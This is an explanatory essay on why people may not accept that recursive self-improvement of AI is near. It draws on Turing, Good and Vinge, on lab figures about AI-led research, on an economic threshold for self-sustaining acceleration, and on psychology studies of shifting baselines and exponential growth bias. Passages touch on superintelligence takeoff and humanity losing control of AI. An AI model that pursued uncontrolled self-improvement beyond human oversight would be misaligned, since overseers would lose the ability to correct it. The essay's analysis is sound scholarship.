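# Why people and institutions may not accept that self-improving AI is near

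## What there is to accept, and the ways acceptance can fail

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Several AI companies are working towards this, and some of their leaders expect it to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many people do not believe this forecast, and they may be right. Others believe it but carry on much as before. Psychologists, historians and pollsters have evidence on why people respond to such forecasts in these ways.

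### The chain of claims

The forecast consists of four claims, each of which depends on the one before. The first is that AI will come near the human level, meaning it will do much, but not all, of a skilled person's intellectual work about as well as that person does. The second is that AI will then take over a growing share of AI research, and the third is that this will speed up progress in AI. The fourth is that the speed-up will last long enough to carry AI past the human level to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Takeoff is the transition from near-human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

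Any step between today's AI and superintelligence could fail to lead to the next. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research much, if writing code was never the bottleneck. Progress could also speed up for a year or two and then run out of easy improvements. Accepting that today's systems are remarkable therefore commits a person to little about superintelligence.

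Part of the dispute over whether recursive self-improvement has begun is about what the term means. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from the most advanced AI, sort the competing definitions in a note (METR, 2026). In all of them, models' abilities help to produce better models. Some writers count any such feedback, some count only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others reserve the term for a process that runs without people. Recursive self-improvement began long ago under the loosest definition but has not begun under the strictest.

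The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) carried *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), a survey of the field up to 21 November 2026. It offers a practical test for recursive self-improvement. The improvement has to persist, and the improved system has to take part in the next round of improvement. A model that finds a better answer by computing for longer fails this test, because the next user gets the same model.

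### Belief, concern, support, action

Acceptance can also mean several things, none of which guarantees the next: believing that the transition is near, being concerned about it, supporting measures to slow or govern it, and acting.

A November 2026 essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is a clear example. He wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that humanity could lose control of it. He thus expressed both belief and concern, and he had unusual power to act on them. Common Dreams reported that he also urged the industry to depart from its "default path". But Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not written that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should intervene. In that essay, at least, Wang offered only vague support and announced no action.

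Governments can stop short of acceptance at other points. In September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed fears about the risks of AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. He refused both concern and support, whatever he believed about how soon the technology would arrive.

The four also don't always come in order. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quoted, denied any risk that superintelligence was coming and said the danger came from the people who control the software. Someone with her view might well support strict rules on AI without believing more than the first part of the chain.

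An explanation for one failure of acceptance may not explain another. A tendency to misjudge compounding growth could keep people from believing that the transition is near, but it does little to explain why an executive or a minister who already believes this does nothing. Explaining that inaction requires looking at incentives, rivals, or what the person thinks anyone else would do. Opinion polls need similar care, because a question about whether people are worried does not measure whether they believe the transition is near.

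### What Turing, Good and Vinge expected

The idea that people would resist the prospect of intelligent machines is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. He then discussed the objections he expected. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it "affects most of us who think about it at all". He expected it to be strong among intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He offered no refutation and thought consolation would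 be more appropriate.

Turing had another explanation of doubt, which does not involve fear. People often told him that a machine could never do some particular thing, such as learn from experience or have a sense of humour, and they usually gave no reason. He put this down to "scientific induction". A person has seen thousands of machines, all built for narrow purposes and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines must be like that. The inference is largely unconscious, and quite sensible given the person's experience. Turing thought the sample was too small, and compared the inference to that of English children, who may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

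Turing's subject was whether machines could think, not takeoff, but he came near takeoff in a passage about machines that alter their own programs to achieve some purpose better. He counted these among the "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He also predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. It is hard to say that this had happened by 2000.

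The statistician I. J. Good took the step from thinking machines to self-improving ones. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The better-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which he drafted in 1963 and amended the next year. There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

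Good observed more silence than resistance around him. He found it curious that people made the point "so seldom outside of science fiction" (the full passage is reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). His own attitude again shows that a person can have some parts of acceptance without others. He believed the point, and he saw the danger, since he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Yet he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

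Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the fullest early account of how the approach of such AI would look to people living through it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, uses "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge expected the singularity to loom over human affairs as it came nearer, "till the notion becomes a commonplace". He did not expect this familiarity to prepare people for its arrival, which "may still be a great surprise". The triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who would have thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

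Vinge wrote that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for a while. He thought they would have a point, because it was probably foolish to expect machines of human intelligence until hardware matched the human brain. Meanwhile, he expected signs to build up, above all the automation of higher and higher kinds of job. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he argued, progress would continue, because each step in automation brings such a large advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that another gets it first. Vinge was describing belief and concern without effective action, thirty-three years before Wang's essay.

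Vinge predicted both that people would doubt the singularity and that they would talk of it constantly, so neither reaction counts as evidence that it is coming. He was more careful about the event itself. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended in late 2026. He also said that if it were not going to happen, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate design work as it grew more complex. In Good's conclusion, the word "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine might find each further improvement harder than the last. The evidence of 2026 bears on that possibility.

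### How far the chain had gone by late 2026

Most of what outsiders know about AI doing AI research comes from the companies that build it, which have reasons both to impress and to warn. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* gives figures from June 2026 for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic reported all of these figures itself, and it cautions that they probably overstate the true gain, since more code is not necessarily better code.

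In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development is directed by AI rather than people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no person in the loop. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Work at that level rose from under 1% of the total in February to 26% in August. No area had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risk. The rise is steep enough that moderate errors would not erase it, though the exact figure of 26% is less reliable.

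Other companies' figures point the same way and leave similar gaps. A chart from OpenAI, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August. (Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves.) But the chart does not show what the spending achieved. At Google, according to 虎嗅网, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for approval, go through with little human interaction. People therefore still do a great deal of work that a headline about AI-written code does not mention.

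The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster a project can go. Suppose that writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The project becomes only twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, and The Decoder reports an example at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck. Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI makes research far more efficient while people keep setting its direction, or self-improvement becomes complete. It places itself in the second for now, and thinks a stall is unlikely because it has seen no flattening of the trend so far.

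Anthropic reported a promising result on whether AI can do the part of research that consists of judgement. It gave Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving it after running for more than 800 cumulative hours, although people had chosen the problem.

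Agents did worse in an outside test, in which researchers at Princeton, Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave them the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and a budget of $3,000 each. The papers' authors then reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature, set up the computing and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were bad at deciding which hypothesis deserved the effort and at noticing when a line of work had failed, and they relied on the most lenient of their automatic reviewers. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers were judging work on their own questions, and the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which later models have surpassed. Still, this result is consistent with the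 earlier one if agents do best once people have decided what to ask.

Some research prototypes already change themselves in a limited way. In 虎嗅网's survey, ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, from 60.0% to 85.6% by revising the tools and memory around an unchanged model. Another method let a mid-sized model edit its own parameters. The model improved over eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse. In one analysis, checking whether a change had helped accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. The survey concludes that the full loop of self-improvement has not closed. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reached much the same view for the policy institute RAND in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, finding that no disclosed system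 sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. They add that outsiders cannot tell how much AI is speeding up the work because the laboratories do not report it systematically.

AI's takeover of research tasks is well under way, but it is much less certain that this has sped up progress. Anthropic's system card of September 2026, which describes a new model and its tests, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. That too is the company's own finding, and it doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up.

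### Whether the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026; latest version 15 September) is the most careful attempt to define what would count as the start of a takeoff. The nine economists avoid the disputed term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning whether AI progress would keep getting faster if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed.

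Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms affect the search for still better ones directly, by making the next discovery easier or harder. They also affect it through AI, since more efficient training gives more capable models and those models help with the search. Economists measure the strength of such effects by elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Let *s* be the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *c* the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities, and *r* the effect of capabilities on the rate of new improvements. Acceleration in algorithmic efficiency sustains itself if

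*s* + (*r* × *c*) > 1.

If the total is below 1, each gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery less than proportionally, and growth gradually dies out. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. In ordinary industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. Whether the total exceeds 1 therefore depends on how much the AI route adds. If *s* were 0.4, for example, *r* × *c* would have to exceed 0.6.

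Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for the ability of AI models, to calculate when acceleration would sustain itself. They find that a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is about 9%, which means AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The estimate draws on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and if those reports overstate the help, as Anthropic says its own do, the true figure is lower. However, the figure seems to have been rising lately, and the researchers do not rule out that it will reach the threshold soon. In the METR note, two of the same economists describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

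AI progress need not be slowing if it is below the threshold, because the condition holds computing power and staff fixed, while companies keep paying for more of both, partly with revenue from better models. Nor would crossing the threshold guarantee superintelligence. If training consists of two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one, then even making that one free would cut the total cost by half and no further. The economists call this a growth spurt. They also allow that AI might improve quickly at optimising algorithms, where answers are easy to check, while its wider usefulness lags. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, since a machine that can design better machines need not set off an explosion if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short. The case for slow change includes more than this model. But the METR note does not find the evidence for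 any one of these obstacles overwhelming, and it says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

With the evidence in this state, a well-informed person can doubt the later claims in the chain without being biased. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything. Turing thought the machine might in principle have been able to, but he noted that the evidence she had gave her no reason to think so. Her doubt was reasonable, though it may have been mistaken. Someone else might doubt only because the prospect is frightening, and still turn out to be right. Settling whether the claims are true requires looking at the machines and the research, not at why people doubt them.

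## How each advance comes to seem ordinary

People can use AI every day, watch it improve, and still not feel that much has changed. One possible reason is that they judge change against the recent past, so what is new soon seems normal. This is called a shifting baseline. Another is the AI effect, the tendency to stop thinking a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it.

### A standard that moves with the change

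People who try a new AI system usually compare it with the AI they remember best, that of the last few years, so they notice only recent progress. After a year or two, the new system seems normal, and they judge the next one against it. Because they never compare the newest system with one from ten years earlier, they don't see how large the total change has become.

Suppose AI's ability has been rising by 10 points a year on some scale for a while. Each year, people compare it with its average over the previous five years. That average equals its level three years earlier, so the gap is always 30 points.

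| Year | Ability now | Average of the previous five years | Gap people notice | Total rise since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 200 | 170 | 30 | 100 |

By year 10, AI has gained 100 points but seems no further ahead of normal than it did at the start.

Doubling can also go unnoticed if people notice ratios rather than differences. Suppose people's sense of normal is the average of the last five years. If AI's ability was 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 over those years and is 32 now, the average is 6.2, and today's AI is about 5.2 times as good as normal. Next year its ability is 64, the average is 12.4, and the ratio is still about 5.2. The ratio stays the same as long as the doubling continues, even though ten years of doubling multiply ability by 1,024. This is separate from people's tendency to misjudge growth rates when they look ahead.

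A moving standard hides steady change, but not change that speeds up. If the yearly gain in the first example went from 10 points to 20, the gap would widen to 40 points in the first year and to 60 within five years. If ability began to quadruple every year instead of doubling, the ratio would climb from 5.2 to about 15. A moving standard might therefore explain why the years before a takeoff fail to impress people. It explains less well why they would miss a fast takeoff as it happened, though they might well notice it late.

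### How quickly people get used to odd weather

Climate researchers have measured how fast a baseline of this kind moves. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Because some places had warmed much more than others since then, the researchers could check whether people remark less on unusual temperatures after several years of them.

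Unusually cold weather made people post more, but not in counties that had had the same kind of cold for more than five years in a row. The pattern is consistent with people comparing the weather with that of two to eight years earlier, and giving the most weight to the years from two to four. People seemed to get used to unusual heat in humid places even faster than to cold, though those estimates were less precise.

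People stopped mentioning the weather, but they had not become more comfortable in it. To test whether people had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened that mood after five to ten years of exposure.

The researchers then applied the moving baseline to high-emissions projections. The United States becomes much hotter over the century compared with the climate of 1981–2010, but the typical year is only slightly warmer than the moving baseline would lead people to expect, and 26% of years seem cooler.

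However, the number of posts about weather does not measure belief, since someone can stop tweeting about the heat and still be convinced that the climate is warming. In a simple first analysis, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change across counties was related to temperatures measured against the moving baseline, but they say this needs more work. They also expect people to get used to floods, storms and wildfires less easily than to average temperatures.

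Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after a story they describe as apocryphal, in which a frog sits in slowly heating water until it dies. Real frogs try to get out as the water becomes uncomfortable, but the evidence about people doesn't depend on the story.

### Temperatures and frozen lakes

Gradual change makes a weak impression for reasons besides memory. Researchers at Princeton showed people a whole record at once and found that its form still affected the impression it made. The idea came partly from the town's Lake Carnegie. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts that the lake had not frozen over for several years in a row, and that residents who barely noticed the warmer winters did notice that they could no longer skate.

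In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the lake. Each participant saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. Half the graphs gave the average winter temperature for each year, and the others showed only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with matching correlations over time, so neither kind contained a stronger trend.

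After the researchers excluded 33 people who had failed an attention check or barely looked at the graph, people who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.6 for people who saw temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect size of *d* = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), where *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The difference is real, but the two groups' answers overlap a great deal. People who saw only the lake record even thought that the temperature had changed more (7.3) than people who saw the temperatures themselves (6.6).

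The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 440 people, when they drew a trend line through the temperatures, and when they used the records of five real lakes. To test a possible explanation, they asked another 398 people whether they could see a point at which the pattern had changed. None of the graphs had one, because the researchers had made the underlying trend perfectly smooth. Even so, 73% of those who saw the lake record said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they saw a sudden shift also rated the effect of climate change higher.

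A statistical model of an ideal observer showed much the same error. Temperatures vary a lot from one winter to the next, so the model could attribute a small rise to ordinary variation. When the data showed only whether it froze each winter, the model more often inferred that the underlying rate had changed at a particular point. Emotion may matter too, since people care more about losing skating than about a few degrees. When Liu and colleagues replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with neutral labels about temperature, they found that emotion explained part of the difference where the trend was weak, but not where it was clear.

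The people who saw temperatures gave an average rating of 6.6 out of 10, so they had noticed the change but found it less dramatic. We can also learn little about the shifting baseline from this experiment, because everyone saw all eighty years in one sitting and had no time to get used to anything. Liu and colleagues leave open whether people would eventually get used to a lake that never freezes.

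### What carries over to AI

Both studies are about the climate, and neither measured how people see AI. The general mechanism probably applies to AI too, since people judge many things besides weather by comparing them with what they remember, but the speed may differ. If people judged AI as they judge the weather, in late 2026 they would be comparing it with the AI of 2018 to 2024, and today's systems should still astonish them. For AI to seem ordinary already, people's standard for it would have to change faster than their standard for weather. That is a guess, but a plausible one, because many people use AI daily and companies release new models every few months.

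Part of the explanation from the lake experiment may not fit AI well. A warming trend is easy to miss because winters vary so much. When Liu and colleagues set their ideal-observer model to assume much less variation in temperature, it became more sensitive to small changes. If the best AI systems improve year after year with few setbacks, the trend should be easier to see than a warming trend. But someone who uses a single chatbot may find that the quality of its answers varies widely within a day, which could hide a good deal of improvement.

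Getting used to AI is also not a mistake in itself. The Twitter users still suffered from the weather they had stopped mentioning, whereas someone who no longer marvels at a useful tool may have lost nothing. That person is mistaken only if they infer from no longer being impressed that little has changed, or that little more will.

Whether a machine can beat the world chess champion is a yes-or-no fact, like whether a lake froze. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a milestone of this kind would impress people more than a slowly rising score. Such milestones might even impress people too much, since the participants saw sudden shifts in records that contained none. A headline announcing that AI "can now" do something may make years of steady progress look like a leap.

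People can notice that a threshold has been crossed without changing what they believe. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* uses survey data from 1,605 people and reports that those who had lived through more record-hot days in 2022 were more likely to think daytime heat had become worse. The record days made no measurable difference to their belief in climate change.

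### The AI effect

AI has passed many yes-or-no milestones, and people have often decided afterwards that the milestone did not mean much. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play checkers well, critics replied that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

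Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, ran experiments on a related reaction to advances in AI. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the idea came to them when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing such news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. They suspected that AI threatened people's sense of being unique, and that people might respond by changing their idea of what makes someone human.

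In one survey, 200 people rated humans and AI on twenty human attributes. Ten were things that AI could also do to some degree, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. Respondents rated humans above AI on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

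In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to check, among other things, whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the result. Altogether, the experiments had 5,111 participants.

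Santoro and Monin found that participants came to see what AI seemed to lack as more essential to being human, and they call this the AI effect. McCorduck described something slightly different, in which critics downgraded whatever the machine had just done. Santoro and Monin expected to find this downgrading too, but they didn't. According to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants did not come to see logic or language as less essential to being human.

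The question was also about being human, not about how intelligent AI is or how fast it is improving. Someone can decide that love matters more than logic and still expect machines to surpass everyone at logic within five years. So the experiments support the idea that AI makes people want to hold on to something distinctly human, but they don't show that this leads people to deny AI's progress. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still react the same way.

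Art is a more direct example of unequal standards. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. They thought it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. People may reasonably care who made a work of art, though, in a way that they needn't care who proved a theorem. The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* reports another experiment, in which some participants judged an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one. They gave more weight to criteria that hardly apply to AI than people who saw only human work did.

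Contact with AI can also have the opposite effect. In the newsletter post *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist pilyoung summarises a study of people who had looked at what ChatGPT can do. They came to question whether the human mind was unique, both in its abilities and in its capacity to feel.

### Evasions and corrections

People who drop a test after a machine passes it may be avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, or they may have learned that the test measured the wrong thing. Often they could not have learned this earlier, because nobody knew how a machine would pass. Their reasons matter more than the change of mind itself. An objection is more convincing if people raised it before the machine succeeded, or if they can say what result would satisfy them instead. It is less convincing if it would also disqualify humans.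 Monin gives the example of people who dismiss AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching", although humans also learn by imitation.

People were mostly right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He turned out to be wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching around 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess.

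The case of Go is more mixed. The game has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's methods to work well. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself. It could only play Go, so people were right to deny that it was generally intelligent. But Santoro told Simmons that people talked "as if we wanted to reassure ourselves that nothing had really changed". A machine had in fact learned a kind of judgement that no programmer knew how to write down as rules, and denying that would be evasive even for someone who was right that AlphaGo lacked general intelligence.

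Machines took much longer to pass Turing's test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a version in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to choose the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of character, judges chose it 73% of the time. A machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50%, so the judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people. The models did much worse without a character to play.

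Philosophers objected to the Turing test long before a machine could pass it. John Searle argued in 1980 that a system could give all the right answers in a conversation without understanding them. Someone who has agreed with him since then has not changed their standard, whether or not his argument is right. Replacement tests proposed after machines began to pass deserve more suspicion. USC Dornsife's *What It Means to Be Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that an updated test might ask whether a machine can cry without being told to. Crying could be relevant to whether machines have feelings, but it has little to do with whether they can think or do AI research.

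In mathematics, people have replaced one test with another within little more than a year. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. An obvious reply was that olympiad problems are puzzles for gifted schoolchildren, with known solutions, and that research is different. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of expert-level mathematics. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* responds similarly to that result, grouping it with other "closed problems with answer keys". That description of the test is correct, but it is not evidence that AI can't do research mathematics. Finding out requires examining AI's attempts at unsolved problems.

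### A test that its makers expected to replace

The ARC-AGI tests differ from the other milestones because their makers planned to replace them as AI improved. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, wrote that we can say AGI has arrived when an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Its tests therefore use unfamiliar puzzles that people find fairly easy. The winner of the first contest solved about 20% of them, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. By the end of 2025, according to Push to Talk, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed 90%, and the foundation had already moved to a harder version.

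Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player into simple games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize published results from 458 human participants in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* and declared, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A few months later, on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 99.9% in one setup and 62.7% in another. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester.

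The two scores come from different ways of running the model. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other setup preserved its internal reasoning between moves. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with rival models, because every company's model can take the test in the standard setup. The higher score is more informative about what Astra can do with software that suits it.

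ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra is AGI. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games follow fixed rules in a closed world, while the foundation's definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is consistent with an argument that Push to Talk quoted before Astra, that an unsolved benchmark gives good reason to think AGI has not arrived, because that argument does not imply that solving the benchmark would prove AGI.

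ARC Prize kept the same standard but lost some evidence. In April it could point to the gap between humans and machines on ARC-AGI-3 as proof that AGI did not exist, but by September the gap had closed in the more generous setup. Anyone who relied on that gap should now be less sure that AGI is absent, even if they still think so, and it would be evasive to stay exactly as sure and wait for the next test.

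### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than ARC Prize. At the press briefing for Astra, he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, and Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered no definition.

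OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials did not formally claim that Astra had met this definition. Astra came closer than its predecessor in some ways. On a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6%, compared with its predecessor's 65.7%, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. On a test of automating multi-step office work, it scored 41.4%.

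Tech Trenches adds that OpenAI did not publish Astra's result on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Live Science reports that Astra ranked much lower than its predecessor had on a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This doesn't prove that Astra falls short of the charter's standard, since even GDPval covers single tasks and not whole jobs, but OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets it.

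Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the standard for AGI, but in this case those announcing success moved it too. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on technological progress, and in September Brockman said that, in his personal judgement, "we're there". The wording of OpenAI's charter stayed the same throughout. Musser likewise writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning "has slipped". Because the term is so loose, people can announce AGI without showing much or deny it without saying what would change their minds.

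The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, gave a better-grounded denial. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and accepted reports of a genuine advance, but he denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and thought the key unknown was how robust Astra's new abilities were. He had also set part of his standard in advance, through a bet on ten tasks that he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. If AI starts completing those tasks, he will have to concede something or explain why they measured the wrong thing.

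The forecast of a takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, not on whether Astra is called AGI. Accepting or rejecting Brockman's announcement is therefore not, by itself, a reason to believe or doubt the forecast.

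## Why compounding progress is underestimated

To judge future progress, people have to extend a trend, and most do this badly when the trend compounds. Something grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every period, as money does at compound interest. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to project such growth as if it were closer to a straight line. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) describes this as a tendency to "linearize" the growth. If AI is improving exponentially, people with this bias will underestimate its future progress, and their error will be larger the further ahead they look.

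### The founding experiments

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the founding experiments on how people judge exponential growth in 1975. In one, participants saw an index rise from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, growing about 2.7-fold each year. They then estimated its value in the tenth year. Growth at the same rate gives about 22,000, but 90% of participants gave less than half that.

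*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a formula for how much people underestimate exponential growth. If a quantity grows by a factor of eᵇ at each step, people extrapolate as though it grew by a factor of about eᵝᵇ, where β is typically below 0.2. For a quantity that grows 2.72-fold a year (*b* = 1), people would typically predict growth of less than about 22% a year. Showing people more of the series didn't improve their predictions.

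People underestimate exponential growth less when the numbers are presented differently. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) gave people series that shrank instead of growing, and the error became considerably smaller. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people how far a disease would spread. When they described the growth as 26% a day, the median answer was 15,000 cases, while the correct answer was about 999,000. When they told another group that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, the median rose to 256,000, still only about a quarter of the correct number. For a slower disease that doubled every eight days, the median answer was slightly too high.

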